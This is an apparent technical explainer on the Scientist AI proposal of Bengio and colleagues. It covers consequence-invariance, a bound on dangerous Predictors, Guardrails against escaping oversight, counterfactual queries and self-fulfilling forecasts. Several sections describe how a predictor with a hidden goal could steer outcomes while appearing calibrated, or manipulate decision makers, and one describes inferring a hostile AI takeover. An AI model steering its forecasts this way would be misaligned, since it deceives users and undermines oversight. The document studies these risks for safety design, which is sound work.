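If training has a 1% chance of turning some network into one that steers towards heads, it must have the same chance of turning the relabelled network into one that steers towards tails.

The paper's example is a random walk. A counter starts at some whole number and moves one step left or right each turn. The chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast, but never falls below 1/4 or rises above 3/4. Any forecast from 1/4 to 3/4 is therefore accurate once published. A forecaster could bring the counter to 10 by forecasting 3/4 whenever the counter is below 10 and 1/4 whenever it is above. A test of accuracy could not catch this manipulation, because all of the forecasts would be accurate.

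Symmetry can. Consider the relabelling that swaps left and right, so that position z becomes −z and a forecast of q becomes 1 − q. An invariant Predictor must satisfy

Q(right | z) = 1 − Q(right | −z)

Let the pull to the right be b(z) = Q(right | z) − 1/2. The condition is then b(−z) = −b(z), so b(0) must be zero. The forecaster aiming at +10 fails the condition because its pull is +1/4 at both 5 and −5, and those two values would need opposite signs.

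A forecaster that aims at zero passes the mirror test. It pulls the counter left with strength 1/4 from every positive position and right with the same strength from every negative one, so it treats the two sides symmetrically. In the long run the counter spends a third of its time at zero and seven ninths within one step of it. With a constant forecast of 1/2, the counter would typically drift about 100 steps from zero over 10,000 turns. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this exception. A forecaster also passes if it steers to +10 from any positive position and to −10 from any negative one. The mirror symmetry rules out a preference between +10 and −10, but a Predictor could still prefer both to all other positions. A loss that rewarded reaching either one would also pass the test, so the explicit ban on such rewards is still necessary.

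More symmetries give more protection. In a variant of the example, the positions form a ring and the starting point is random. The Predictor then has to give the same forecast at every position, so it can't aim at any of them, including zero. Real situations rarely have such symmetry. To count as a symmetry, a relabelling that swapped a bank's survival and its collapse would have to preserve the probabilities of everything that follows, but the two have different consequences. The paper leaves open how many useful symmetries the real world has, and notes that the formal condition is hard to test from a system's behaviour.

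### A bound on dangerous Predictors

Even without a reward for causing harm, training might produce a harmful Predictor by accident. To limit the chance of this, Bengio and colleagues first choose a harm H, such as the system escaping human oversight. They compare the probability of H if answers are released through the Guardrail, which blocks answers with a high estimated risk, with its probability if no answers are ever released. A Predictor is dangerous if releasing its answers raises the log-odds of H, ln(p / (1 − p)), by more than a tolerance A_safe. With a tolerance of 0.5, a Predictor that raised the probability of H from 1% to 2% would count as dangerous, because the log-odds would rise by 0.70. These probabilities come from the ideal posterior Pₙ, so a hazard doesn't count if there is no sign of it in the data.

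Training involves chance, so it gives a probability distribution over Predictors. Let ν₀ be the distribution before training and νₜ the distribution after t steps. The authors sort all Predictors into narrow bands by their loss and define two factors:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any loss band before training.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times training can multiply that share, in any band and at any step.

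The theorem says that at every step of training,

νₜ(dangerous) ≤ C_bad · R_shell

The proof adds up the danger over the bands B:

νₜ(dangerous) = Σ νₜ(dangerous | B) · νₜ(B)

≤ Σ C_bad · ν₀(dangerous | B) · νₜ(B)

≤ C_bad · R_shell · Σ νₜ(B) = C_bad · R_shell

The first inequality uses the definition of C_bad, and the second uses that of R_shell. The last sum is 1 because every Predictor belongs to exactly one band. If one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in the worst band, and training multiplies that share by at most a thousand, the chance of a dangerous result is at most one in a million. If training could multiply the share by a billion, the bound would be 1 and therefore uninformative.

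The theorem is only algebra, as the authors acknowledge. Its proof does not use the fixed dataset, the recording of claims or consequence-invariance. The inequality would also hold for a training process that deliberately rewarded harm, though C_bad would then be enormous. The safety case depends on the assumption that both factors are small, and nobody can compute either directly.

Consequence-invariance is the main reason to expect a small C_bad. Because training gets no signal about harm, it can concentrate on dangerous Predictors only if they happen to share some feature that it does favour. The case for a small R_shell is less secure. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guarantee protects against anything a randomly initialised network could not do except by incredible luck, and that not much evil can come from such a network. But in a low-loss band, the comparison is with random networks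 that already happen to be as accurate as a trained one. Such networks would be very capable, and too rare to find by ordinary sampling. The authors accept that the argument requires dangerous Predictors to be rare at every level of loss. They suggest that researchers search for them in narrow bands, perhaps with sampling methods from statistical physics. Finding many would refute the assumption that they are rare, though a search that found none would not prove it.

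The paper also gives a weaker result that does not rely on the assumption about C_bad. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches Pₙ, and the released system becomes as safe as Pₙ would be behind the same Guardrail. This requires Pₙ itself to be safe over a whole deployment, and it gives no assurance about any finitely trained network.

### One fault in place of 10,000 errors

Bengio and colleagues illustrate how small R_shell might be with a mental-health chatbot that has a Predictor as its Guardrail. They suppose that seriously harming 100 users would require the Predictor to pass 100 risky replies per user as safe, which makes 10,000 errors. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any particular error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all of them is

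0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

The authors call the 1% illustrative and note that the theorem does not assume independence. But the tiny number comes entirely from assuming independence. Suppose that one Predictor in a million has failed to learn that flattery can slowly deepen a delusion, and might therefore misjudge all 10,000 replies. The share of dangerous Predictors would then be about 10^−6, and adding more users or longer conversations would not reduce it. Such faults are plausible because a neural network uses the same weights to answer many questions, which lets it generalise but can also spread a mistake across many answers.

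Some shared faults would be harmless. The Guardrail compares the risk of releasing a reply with the risk of withholding it, so an error that lowered both log-odds equally would cancel out. A shared fault would matter only if it hid how the reply changes the risk, as a failure to recognize flattery would.

The proposed answer relies on the loss bands. A broad fault affects many answers, so it raises the loss and tends to move the Predictor into a different band. A narrow fault can leave the Predictor in the same band, but only a few such faults would support a single harmful plan. Training must also give questions about harm a minimum weight, so that errors on them raise the loss.

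They support this with a geometric argument that treats a Predictor's errors as a vector in a space with a million dimensions, 10,000 of which matter for the harm. If the vector points in a random direction, on average 1% of its squared length lies in the harmful dimensions. By their formula, the chance that at least 5% does is below 10^−8,900. This estimate depends on the direction being random, but not on there being 10,000 independent errors.

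The answer weakens the objection but does not remove it. Moving a faulty Predictor to another band does not take it out of the calculation, because R_shell is the largest share in any band. A refined version of the bound weights each band by how often training visits it, which helps if training soon leaves the bands where broad faults are common. A narrow fault may also add very little to the loss. If questions about flattery and delusion carry one ten-thousandth of the training weight, an error that adds 1 to the loss on each of them adds only 0.0001 to the total. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate could collapse if harmful errors lie in "flat" directions, in which a network can change greatly with little effect on its loss. Experiments on trained networks are needed to determine whether a shared fault in harm estimates lies in such a direction.

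### Trials of the training method

No published trial of the full training method had been found by early December 2026. In late November, the only experiment on LawZero's *Research* page tested existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The models could detect when someone had disturbed their internal activity, often with perfect accuracy. This matters for safety because a model might use such clues to tell that it is in training. However, the experiment did not involve training a Scientist AI. The page is not a complete list, since it omits the 2026 safety argument.

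Bengio told 80,000 Hours about two kinds of planned trial. In one, researchers would train small models, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, from scratch on the new objective and data, then compare the honesty and ability of each with those of an ordinary model of the same size and training data. In the other, they would take a larger existing model and continue its training with the Scientist AI objective. This is much cheaper and would give a more capable system, but it loses the mathematical guarantee, which requires training from scratch. Bengio hopes deception will fall steadily as this extra training goes on.

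Showing that the models keep their abilities may be difficult. Bengio said his team had found that most open-weight models score worse on standard benchmarks after a little extra training of any kind, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to those tests. A drop in scores after Scientist AI training would therefore not show that the method itself had damaged the models' abilities. Better honesty scores would not reveal the size of C_bad or R_shell either, because a dangerous Predictor could be rare enough not to appear in a small trial.

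In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip maker NVIDIA for training and evaluating core components at scale. According to Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a Guardrail for other companies' AI systems.

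## Asking what would happen if the answer were never read

If a question doesn't specify whether people will read the answer, even an honest Predictor may have several correct answers, because people's reactions to each one could make it true. The 2025 Scientist AI proposal suggests adding a premise to the question. The operator can ask for the probability of an event supposing that a program deletes the output at once, in which case only one probability is correct. The premise can also be that the output has no influence on the world, or that someone will take a fixed precaution whatever the output is.

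The proposal compares this to putting the AI in a virtual sandbox, but the sandbox exists only in the question. People do read the answer, so a Predictor with its own goal could still distort it. Unlike the erasure reward, which removes an incentive during training, the premise only specifies which world an honest Predictor should describe.

Ordinary training doesn't determine whether a language model will account for its own influence when someone asks it about the future. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) points out that the model's predictions have never influenced the past text it learns from, so training doesn't reward it for accounting for that influence. Training doesn't reward it for ignoring the influence either, because the text contains no cases where its predictions should have had an effect and did not.

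The 2025 proposal describes other ways agency might return that the premise doesn't prevent. If a user asks for a plan of action, the most likely plans may resemble those of an agent that maximises a reward, and supposing that nobody reads a plan doesn't make it safer to carry out. A theory of the world might also contain hidden instructions and still explain the data. The proposal relies on the prior to make such theories unlikely. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior probability, so ten bits of hidden instructions make the theory 1,024 times less likely, and an elaborate scheme would need many more bits. The proposal says this danger needs further study.

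### Four questions about one bank

"Will this bank fail this year?" can mean several things, with answers that can differ widely. Suppose that out of 1,000 similar banks, 200 are weak and 800 are sound. If depositors hear nothing, half of the weak banks and 2% of the sound ones fail. If the oracle publishes a warning, depositors withdraw their money, and 80% of the weak banks and 20% of the sound ones fail. The oracle has seen inspection reports, and it normally warns about 150 of the weak banks and, by mistake, 50 of the sound ones.

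- An observational query asks how likely a bank is to fail, given that the oracle has warned about it. Of the 200 banks with a warning, 120 weak ones and 10 sound ones fail, so P(fail | warning) = 130/200 = 65%.
- An interventional query asks how likely a bank is to fail if an operator makes the oracle issue a warning whatever the bank's condition. The warning is then no evidence of weakness, and P(fail | do(warning)) = (160 + 160)/1,000 = 32%.
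- A counterfactual query, in the sense used for oracles, asks how likely a bank is to fail if a program deletes the answer whatever it is. P(fail | do(deleted)) = (100 + 16)/1,000, or about 12%.
- A counterfactual query in Pearl's sense looks back at a particular case. The oracle warned about a bank, and the bank failed. The probability that it would have failed without the warning is somewhere between 35% and 58%.

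*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) summarises the standard method for Pearl's kind of counterfactual: infer the hidden circumstances from what happened, replace the action, and predict the outcome through the same mechanism. For the bank, the first step shows that 120 of the 130 banks that failed after a warning were weak. The second step replaces the warning with silence. In the third step, 75 of the 150 weak banks with a warning and one of the 50 sound ones would fail.

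If a warning never saves a bank, the 76 banks that would fail without one are all among the 130 that did fail, so 58% of the 130 (76/130) would have failed anyway. But a warning might save some banks by prompting a rescue, in which case the share could be as low as 35% (45/130). More data of the same kind would not narrow this range, because each bank either receives a warning or does not, and nobody sees both outcomes for the same bank.

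The difference between the second and third answers shows an operator that publishing a warning about an average bank raises its risk of failure by about 20 percentage points. The observational figure of 65% cannot show this, because it combines the damage done by the warning with the weakness that prompted it.

### Learning of a deletion and causing one

The deletion of a forecast can itself be evidence about what was being forecast. Suppose staff sometimes delete a forecast of whether a bank will fail before anyone reads it. They do this for 20 of the 200 weak banks, because they fear a run, and by accident for 8 of the 800 sound ones. Ten of those 20 weak banks fail and hardly any of the sound ones do, so the probability of failure given a deletion is about 36%. If a program instead deletes forecasts regardless of the bank's condition, the probability is 12%. An operator who writes "assuming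 that my staff deleted the answer" may therefore get an answer about three times as high as it should be.

Hubinger and colleagues describe this effect in language models, which they treat as predictors of what a set of "cameras" will record. Such a model treats a prompt as something the cameras have recorded and infers what probably led to it. In their example, the prompt is that Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he went home to his family, but one that has the information that he grew up there might infer an earthquake.

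An answer that nobody reads calls for a similar explanation. People rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so the model might conclude that a deceptive AI has already taken over. Suppose that the model gives a hidden takeover a prior probability of one in 100,000, and that after a takeover the answer would go unread half the time. If people otherwise ignore an answer only once in a million times, Bayes' rule gives

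P(takeover | unread) ≈ 0.000005 / (0.000005 + 0.000001) ≈ 83%

The model would then describe a world controlled by a hostile AI, and its answer might include text which that AI wrote. The numbers are invented, but the effect occurs whenever the premise is much more likely under the strange explanation than under the ordinary one.

Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommend using a random draw, like the one that triggers an erasure event, to decide whether people ignore the answer. The question then assumes that the draw came out in favor of ignoring it. If that result has a 1% chance, the same calculation puts the probability of a takeover at about one in 2,000. This is far below 83%, but still 50 times the prior, because a hostile AI might have rigged the draw. If the model were certain that nothing could rig it, the probability would stay at one in 100,000, but observations alone cannot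 give the model that certainty.

Very unlikely premises cause other problems. The people in the predicted world may notice the strange coincidence, decide that they are living in a simulation and behave oddly. The model may also treat its input as a prompt rather than a record of events, and then predict how a person would continue the prompt.

Setting the deletion with do(deleted) avoids the inference and leaves the probability of a takeover at one in 100,000, just as it leaves the number of weak banks at 200. However, a language model of the kind that Hubinger and colleagues describe accepts only observations. An operator can show it a report that someone deleted the answer, but the model will still infer a reason for the deletion. The Scientist AI's Predictor, by contrast, is supposed to answer questions that contain interventions. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles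 via Lattice Theory*, adds that the distinction between conditioning and intervening matters only if the predictor models the process that produces its own output. If someone outside supplies a hypothetical answer, the two give the same result.

As with random erasure, other predictors are a problem because people might read a second AI's forecast of the deleted answer. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think the premise probably has to describe a world with no powerful AI systems. They are generally pessimistic about asking a model to suppose that people ignore its output. A forecast for such a world would also be a poor guide for a bank whose depositors and competitors use powerful AI.

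### Holtman's blank screen

An operator can also build the premise into the machine, so that nobody has to put it into words. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, describes an oracle that displays its answers on a screen and erases them only in a simulation. The design uses two models. The "learning world" represents reality, where people read every answer. The "planning world" is a projection inside the oracle, where the screen always stays blank. For a question about events two time steps ahead, the oracle works as follows:

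1. From its record of past events, it learns a function L that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and the text on the screen.
2. It starts the planning world from the present state and runs L forward for two steps, with a blank screen each time.
3. It scores the possible answers against the projected outcome and selects the one with the highest expected score.
4. It displays that answer on the real screen.

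The chosen answer never appears on the simulated screen, so it can't change the outcome that determines its score. Unlike random erasure, this design also lets users read every answer.

Holtman creates a counterfactual world by editing a model of the factual one, and illustrates this with two dice. In the edited game, the red die has a six on every face, while the green die is still fair. The blank screen is also an edit made by the designer, so the oracle doesn't need to find a reason for it.

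L is hard to learn because the screen always shows an answer in reality. The record therefore contains no examples of people reacting to a blank screen. Holtman notes that random erasures in the real world would supply some, but users would then lose answers again. The alternative is to learn from occasions when people asked about something else. An answer about rainfall contains no information about a bank, so the days when people asked about rainfall show how depositors behave without a forecast for the bank.

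This substitute is imperfect. In the planning world, people have just asked about the bank and received nothing. They may take the silence as bad news or consult a second oracle, which Holtman acknowledges would make the answers harder to interpret. Mistakes would also be hard to notice. After a real erasure, the operators can compare the forecast with what happened, but they can't do this if the blank screen exists only in the planning world, because the forecast outcome never occurs.

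### Premises that contradict the data

A premise can be so false that the question has no answer. A conditional probability is a ratio:

P(y | x) = P(x, y) / P(x)

A reported probability q is therefore correct if q · P(x) = P(x, y). Suppose the training data include yesterday's newspaper, which printed the oracle's forecast on its front page. An operator asks how likely the bank is to fail, given that nobody ever saw that forecast. This premise contradicts the data, so P(x) and P(x, y) are both zero. The condition becomes q · 0 = 0, which every q satisfies.

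The 2025 proposal treats this as a safety problem and compares it to the rule in logic that anything follows from a contradiction. If training accepts every number equally, a hidden goal could determine which number the Predictor gives, allowing it to steer its readers without losing accuracy. Nothing in the output would reveal the problem. The later design by Bengio and colleagues assigns every query a number strictly between 0 and 1, so a meaningless answer looks like any other.

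If a premise is very unlikely but not impossible, the question has a defined answer, but a small estimation error can change it greatly. Suppose P(x) is one in a billion and P(x, y) is one in ten billion, so the correct answer is 10%. Overestimating P(x, y) by five in ten billion would change the answer to 60%. A network that estimates the ratio directly avoids dividing two tiny numbers, but it has hardly any examples to learn from.

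Operators can avoid some contradictions by asking before they publish the answer, while they can still delete it. But if they never delete an answer, the condition "given that the answer was deleted" may still have probability zero, and conditioning on it would then mean dividing by zero. The intervention do(deleted) avoids this by replacing the rule that decides whether people see the answer, and the causal model then predicts what follows. The model may have little evidence about such a case, which is the difficulty Holtman's oracle has with blank screens.

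For yesterday's newspaper, the operators need Pearl's method. They first use the facts, including the publication, to infer the bank's condition, and then suppose that nothing was published. The facts describe the day as it happened and the premise describes an alternative version of it, so they don't contradict each other. But this method requires a causal model, and as with the failed bank, the model may give only a range.

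### The world in which people do read the answer

Heitzig, who works at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, objects to the premise even when it is consistent. Someone who asks an oracle a question intends to read the answer, so they already know that the condition "assuming that I never learn this answer" will be false. If the outcome depends on what they believe after reading the answer, the answer describes what would have happened had they not read it, rather than what will happen.

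The bank example shows how large the error can be. Suppose depositors treat any published forecast of a 10% or higher risk of failure as a warning, and the counterfactual query gives 12%. The oracle publishes this figure, depositors withdraw their money, and the risk rises to 32%. The forecast was correct for a world where nobody read it, but a depositor who relied on it would underestimate the risk by 20 percentage points.

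The objection shows that 12% is the wrong figure for that depositor, but a regulator could still use it. To decide whether to publish a warning, the regulator needs to know what will happen with and without one. The figure misleads only readers who take it as a forecast of what will happen now that they have read it, so anyone who publishes it should state next to it that it assumes the answer is never read.

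Heitzig presents the advice to ask only counterfactual questions as coming partly from Fornasiere and colleagues, and takes deletion as its simplest form. Their overview of the Scientist AI recommends a different kind of counterfactual question. During training, they would ask what the probability of an event would be if the estimator were to output q, even if it would really give another answer, and repeat this for different values of q. In the terms used here, these are interventional queries about the answer. The bank's risk is 12% if q is 5%, because depositors stay calm, and 32% if q is 20%.

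The wrong-world objection applies to the deletion wording in the 2025 proposal. It doesn't apply in the same way to these questions, because someone who reads a forecast of 20% is in a world where the oracle answered 20%.

Asking about each possible answer also has drawbacks. It gives a separate probability for each one, and someone still has to decide which answer to publish. If several would be correct once published, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a choice that ignores the consequences, such as the answer that commits least about the future. They also say that evaluating these questions accurately is an open problem. Part of the difficulty, as Heitzig notes, is that the oracle gives only one answer on each occasion. If it publishes 20%, the records cover only how depositors reacted to 20%, and their reaction to 5% remains a guess.

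### Which questions react to their answers

The size of the error depends on how much the outcome changes when people read the answer. For example, an AI might forecast that a share price will fall, assuming that no one reads the forecast. If a large fund publishes the forecast, investors sell and the price falls further than predicted. If one small investor reads it in private, the price hardly moves and the forecast remains nearly correct. The wording may therefore work for private questions but not public ones.

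Similarly, a forecast of an easy election win might persuade some of the favourite's supporters to stay at home, or lead the rival party to move its money elsewhere. The answer to a counterfactual query predicts the race without those reactions. A campaign manager who wants to know how the forecast itself will affect the race has to ask an interventional query.

The effect of a warning depends on how people respond. Suppose that a flood will kill 200 people if nobody hears of it and 10 if the town evacuates. The counterfactual query gives 200, so the mayor can see why an evacuation is necessary. Holtman notes that people who ask an oracle about future risks want forecasts that will prove false because someone acted on them. A warning that a bank may fail can instead make failure more likely, because depositors withdraw their money to be safe. The counterfactual query describes the danger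 in both cases, but only the interventional query shows whether publication would reduce it.

Assuming that no one will read the answer makes no difference to a mathematical question, such as whether a 300-digit number is prime, or to the date of the next eclipse. Past events are also fixed, so an oracle can explain why a bank failed last year without changing the cause. But a question that seems to be about the past may be partly about the future. An answer about whether the bank's chairman lied can't change what the chairman did, but it may affect what an inquiry finds if the investigators read it.

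Hubinger and colleagues consider asking a predictor only about the past, so that its answers can't influence what they describe. One version covers the period between the predictor's last training data and its construction, which is safer but narrow. The other allows questions about an altered past, such as one where AI research developed more slowly. This could produce years of imagined research, but the predictor would have to disregard what it knows really happened.

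Both versions may also fail if the predictor knows that it exists. A predictor that is unsure when its developers built it might predict a past in which it is already running and people are reading its answers. Self-fulfilling forecasts would then be possible again. They might come true only in that imagined past, but Hubinger and colleagues warn that some could also come true in the real world.

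## Answers that take their own effect into account

A forecast for a world where nobody reads it can mislead the people who do read it. The alternative is to look for an answer that stays correct after people have read it and reacted. Bengio and colleagues write this condition as

q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q))

The right-hand side is the Predictor's probability of y if the operators publish the answer q. We can write this probability as a reaction function f(q). An answer q is self-consistent if f(q) = q.

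Company 20 in Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment earns 6 if nobody reads a forecast, and its reaction function is f(p) = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6p. Setting f(p) equal to p gives

p = 4.2 + 0.6p, so 0.4p = 4.2 and p = 10.5

The counterfactual answer is 6, and the self-consistent answer is 10.5. An oracle can also find 10.5 by starting at 6 and repeatedly replacing its forecast with the profit that forecast would produce. Each step closes 40% of the remaining gap.

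### One solution, several or none

Company 20's equation has a single solution because raising the forecast by 1 raises the profit by only 0.6. The same holds whenever the outcome always moves by less than the forecast does. If each extra unit of forecast added a full unit of profit, the equation would be p = 4.2 + p, which has no solution. A probability must lie between 0 and 1, so a continuous reaction function for a probability always has at least one solution.

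Sudden reactions are less orderly. The bank in the previous section fails with a probability of 12% if depositors stay calm and 32% if they take fright. The number of solutions depends on what triggers the reaction:

- If any forecast of 10% or more frightens depositors, as before, only 32% is self-consistent.
- If it takes a forecast of 20% or more, both 12% and 32% are self-consistent.
- Suppose that depositors never panic, but the government rescues any bank with a forecast of 10% or more, which cuts the risk to 5%. No forecast is then self-consistent, because a lower one leaves the risk at 12% and a higher one brings it down to 5%.

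When no answer satisfies the equation, Bengio and colleagues would let the Scaffold release the answer that comes closest. For the bank that might be rescued, a forecast just under 10% misses by about 2 percentage points, while a forecast of 10% misses by 5. The closest answer, though chosen only for accuracy, therefore prevents the rescue and leaves the bank with a 12% risk instead of 5%.

### Choosing an answer is choosing an outcome

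With several solutions, accuracy doesn't settle the matter at all. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts the probability of a bank run. Readers react according to

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The forecasts 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all self-consistent. A run has a 10% chance of happening if the newspaper prints 0.1, and a 90% chance if it prints 0.9. A system with a hidden preference for bank runs could therefore forecast 0.9 every time and still look perfectly calibrated. The problem is worse in the random walk used earlier to illustrate consequence-invariance, where every forecast from 1/4 to 3/4 comes true.

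When several forecasts would each be accurate if announced, an oracle needs some way to choose between them. Rubi and Johannes argue that it would need to share human values to choose the one that is best for humanity, and people turned to oracles to avoid having to build such a system. In their example, a forecast of 80% for outcome A and 20% for B would be accurate, and so would one of 30% and 70%. An oracle that maximises its expected score would choose the first because the outcome is easier to predict, giving an expected squared error of 0.16 instead of 0.21.

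An oracle that simply reports its probabilities has no such preference. Rubi and Johannes think training might well produce this kind, because when forecasts have no effect, honest reporting already gets the best score and extra calculation adds nothing. Something must still determine which self-consistent forecast the oracle gives, perhaps which one it happens to find first. Rubi and Johannes also expect self-consistent forecasts to look good to their readers, who would not go along with a forecast that leads to a bad outcome for them. A bank run is an exception, because it is sensible for each depositor to withdraw money when others are doing so, even though together they ruin the bank.

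The wording of a question can give it more than one self-consistent answer. Each of the 26 companies has only one self-consistent profit forecast, equal to 1.75 times what it would earn if no one read a forecast. But suppose investors ask which company will earn the most, and the oracle publishes a forecast only for the company it names. Without a forecast, company 1 would earn 25 and company 11 would earn 15. Naming company 11 and publishing its self-consistent forecast would raise its profit to 26.25, more than company 1's 25. Any of the first eleven companies is therefore a correct answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider such questions the worst to ask an oracle whose answers people read, because the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it. They recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives it.

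### What scoring rules can and cannot fix

The usual rule for scoring forecasts, squared error, does not solve the problem. In the newspaper example, the expected squared error is 0.09 for a forecast of 0.1 or 0.9, and 0.24 for 0.6. If the AI announces that a run is certain, readers make it 94.6% likely, and the expected squared error falls to 0.054, the lowest of any forecast. An AI that minimised this error would exaggerate the danger and cause the run.

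Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper scoring rule removes the problem in general. For any rule that gives honest forecasters a unique best report in ordinary cases, they construct a reaction with only one self-consistent answer and a different answer that scores better. They also show that for smooth reaction functions drawn at random, the best-scoring answer is almost never self-consistent, leaving aside forecasts of exactly 0 or 1.

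The error is smaller when forecasts have less influence. With two outcomes and squared-error scoring, it is at most half the slope of the reaction function. For example, if raising a forecast by 10 percentage points never moves the true probability by more than 1 point, the best-scoring forecast is at most 5 points off. In simulations of 948 random reactions with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the resulting probabilities, on a scale where the greatest possible distance is about 1.4.

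For questions with two outcomes, a scoring rule designed by Oesterheld and colleagues can make the error as small as the designer likes, provided there is a known limit on the forecast's influence. However, the rule penalizes mistakes very unevenly. If the outcome's probability can move as much as the forecast does, holding the error to 0.01 means penalizing a small mistake near a probability of 2/3 about 130,000 times as heavily as the same mistake near 1/2. A network trained this way might forecast poorly where the penalties are small. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has very uneven penalties, and that no rule can give the guarantee for questions with three outcomes. When a two-outcome question has several self-consistent answers, their rule favours either the highest or the lowest.

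They suggest holding the outcome fixed while adjusting the forecast to match it, then updating the outcome and repeating. This procedure took company 20 from 6 to 10.5, and it gives the forecaster no reason to prefer one solution to another. However, the starting point then determines which solution the procedure reaches. For the newspaper, a first guess of 0.5 falls to 0.1, while a first guess of 0.7 rises to 0.9.

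*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) takes a different approach. A forecast often affects the outcome by influencing someone's decision, so the decision maker can ask for a separate forecast for each option. This removes the loop but gives the predictor a new incentive to steer the decision maker toward a worse option if its outcome is easier to predict. Suppose that project A has a 50% chance of success and project B has 25%, and that the predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the predictor reports honestly, the decision maker picks A, and the predictor's expected score is −0.69. If it claims that A has only a 20% chance, the decision maker picks B, and the predictor's expected score rises to −0.56.

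Hudson's remedy is to use two or more predictors and score each on how much more accurate it is than its rivals. For each project, the decision maker believes the most favourable forecast. Suppose two predictors both say A has a 20% chance. If one switches to its honest forecast of 50%, A gets chosen and that predictor beats the other by 0.22. A predictor no longer gains by steering the decision maker towards a project that is easier to predict, because this helps both predictors equally.

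Hudson proves that whenever no predictor can gain by changing its report, the decision maker picks the best option and all the predictors have been honest about that option. Any scoring rule that achieves this without ranking the outcomes must be zero-sum, so one predictor's gain is another's loss. Such incentives for honesty are therefore unlikely to arise by accident.

In a small experiment with eight possible actions, networks trained without a rival became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate overall, and their users stopped getting better results. Zero-sum training against a rival prevented this and also reduced manipulation that a network had already learned.

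The proof assumes that all the predictors have the same information, although the experiment also worked with predictors that disagreed. The options also have to be detailed enough that a forecast can't change the outcome of the option it describes. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant. If one forecast is for a disappointing lunch, the professor may still go there but order something cheap, which makes the forecast come true. The method suits a regulator deciding whether to publish a warning, but it suits a public forecast less well because nobody can list the combined decisions of thousands of depositors.

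### From a sandboxed question to an audited choice

Training the Scientist AI on the results of its published forecasts would break the ban on rewarding an answer's effects, so its designers need another way to handle those effects. The 2025 proposal relied on counterfactual wording as a sandbox. By July 2026, Bengio and colleagues instead required developers to train the Predictor on interventional queries about its own released answers, such as how likely a bank run is if the system publishes a forecast of 0.9.

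Developers could generate such queries from small causal models. They could also set up toy situations in which a forecast influences the outcome, and add the observed outcomes to the training data. The Predictor must not receive any learning signal through the released answer.

Specifying the published answer in the query moves the choice among solutions out of the neural network. The prior and the data then normally determine a single correct probability. The Predictor can assign a bank run a probability of 0.1 if the newspaper prints 0.1, and 0.9 if it prints 0.9, without choosing between them. Only the Scaffold makes that choice, when it selects what to release, and the Scaffold is ordinary code that people can inspect.

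Bengio and colleagues require the Scaffold to choose by explicit, audited criteria, including how closely an answer satisfies the self-consistency equation, how well calibrated the Predictor is on fixed data, and how likely the answer is to lead to harm. The first two can't decide between self-consistent answers, because all of them satisfy the equation equally well and the Predictor's calibration on fixed data doesn't depend on which one the Scaffold releases. That leaves the estimate of harm, which favours printing 0.1 in the newspaper example.

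The rule makes the choice visible, but choosing an answer still means choosing an outcome, and somebody has to define harm. Hardly anyone wants a bank run, but a forecast that lifts a share price helps people who own the share and hurts those about to buy it, and there may be no neutral way to choose between two self-fulfilling election forecasts. The harm estimates also come from the Predictor, so its errors would carry over into the choice. It is unclear how far the paper's safety bound covers this step, because the guarded system, as formally defined, releases either the Predictor's estimate or nothing.

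The new training also teaches the Predictor how people react to each thing it might say, which a manipulative system would need to know. The case for the Predictor's safety therefore depends more on the ban on rewarding it for the effects of its answers.

### Reporting a set fixed by a rule

Heitzig wants to remove the oracle's choice between self-consistent forecasts by having it report a set of probabilities. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. The forecasts 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 are each self-consistent, but 0.8 is unstable because a slightly different forecast would start a drift towards one of the others. If the oracle gives no answer, the chance of success is 0.4.

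The oracle could simply list all three values, but the founder would react to the list as well. Heitzig assumes that a vague answer unsettles her and pulls the result back towards 0.4:

f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) · g(m) + 0.6w · 0.4

Here C is the reported set, m is the midpoint between its lowest and highest values, w is the distance between those values, and g(m) is her chance of success if she hears the single number m. For the list of three, m is 0.5 and w is 0.8, so her chance is 0.41, which isn't on the list.

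Requiring the result to lie somewhere in the set is too weak. The set containing only 0.1 passes, and so does the set containing only 0.9, so the oracle would still have to choose. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 also passes, and it says nothing. Heitzig therefore asks for more:

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

The founder may narrow the answer C to any part C′ and act on that. The condition requires that the outcome still be in C, and that C contain only outcomes that can arise this way. The Knaster–Tarski theorem, a result about operations that preserve order, guarantees that a smallest such set exists, and the oracle must report that set.

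The oracle can build the set up from nothing:

1. With no answer, the chance of success is 0.40, so 0.40 goes into the set.
2. If the founder hears 0.40, her chance falls to 0.31, so 0.31 goes in.
3. If she hears 0.31 alone, her chance is 0.23, and if she hears both numbers, it is 0.27. Both go in.

The values drift down towards 0.1 and never pass the tipping point at 0.8. The minimal answer contains every value from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9, even though both would come true if the oracle announced them. Heitzig's even-handed alternative starts with the baseline and all three self-consistent values, and grows to cover the full range from 0.10 to 0.90.

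A third version allows only unbroken intervals and is much easier to compute. Heitzig proves that under certain conditions the interval runs from the baseline to the value that repeated correction reaches. The main conditions are that a higher forecast never lowers the outcome, and that a range never provokes a reaction outside the reactions to its individual members. For company 20, the interval is 6 to 10.5. The startup example doesn't meet the second condition, but its interval is still 0.10 to 0.40.

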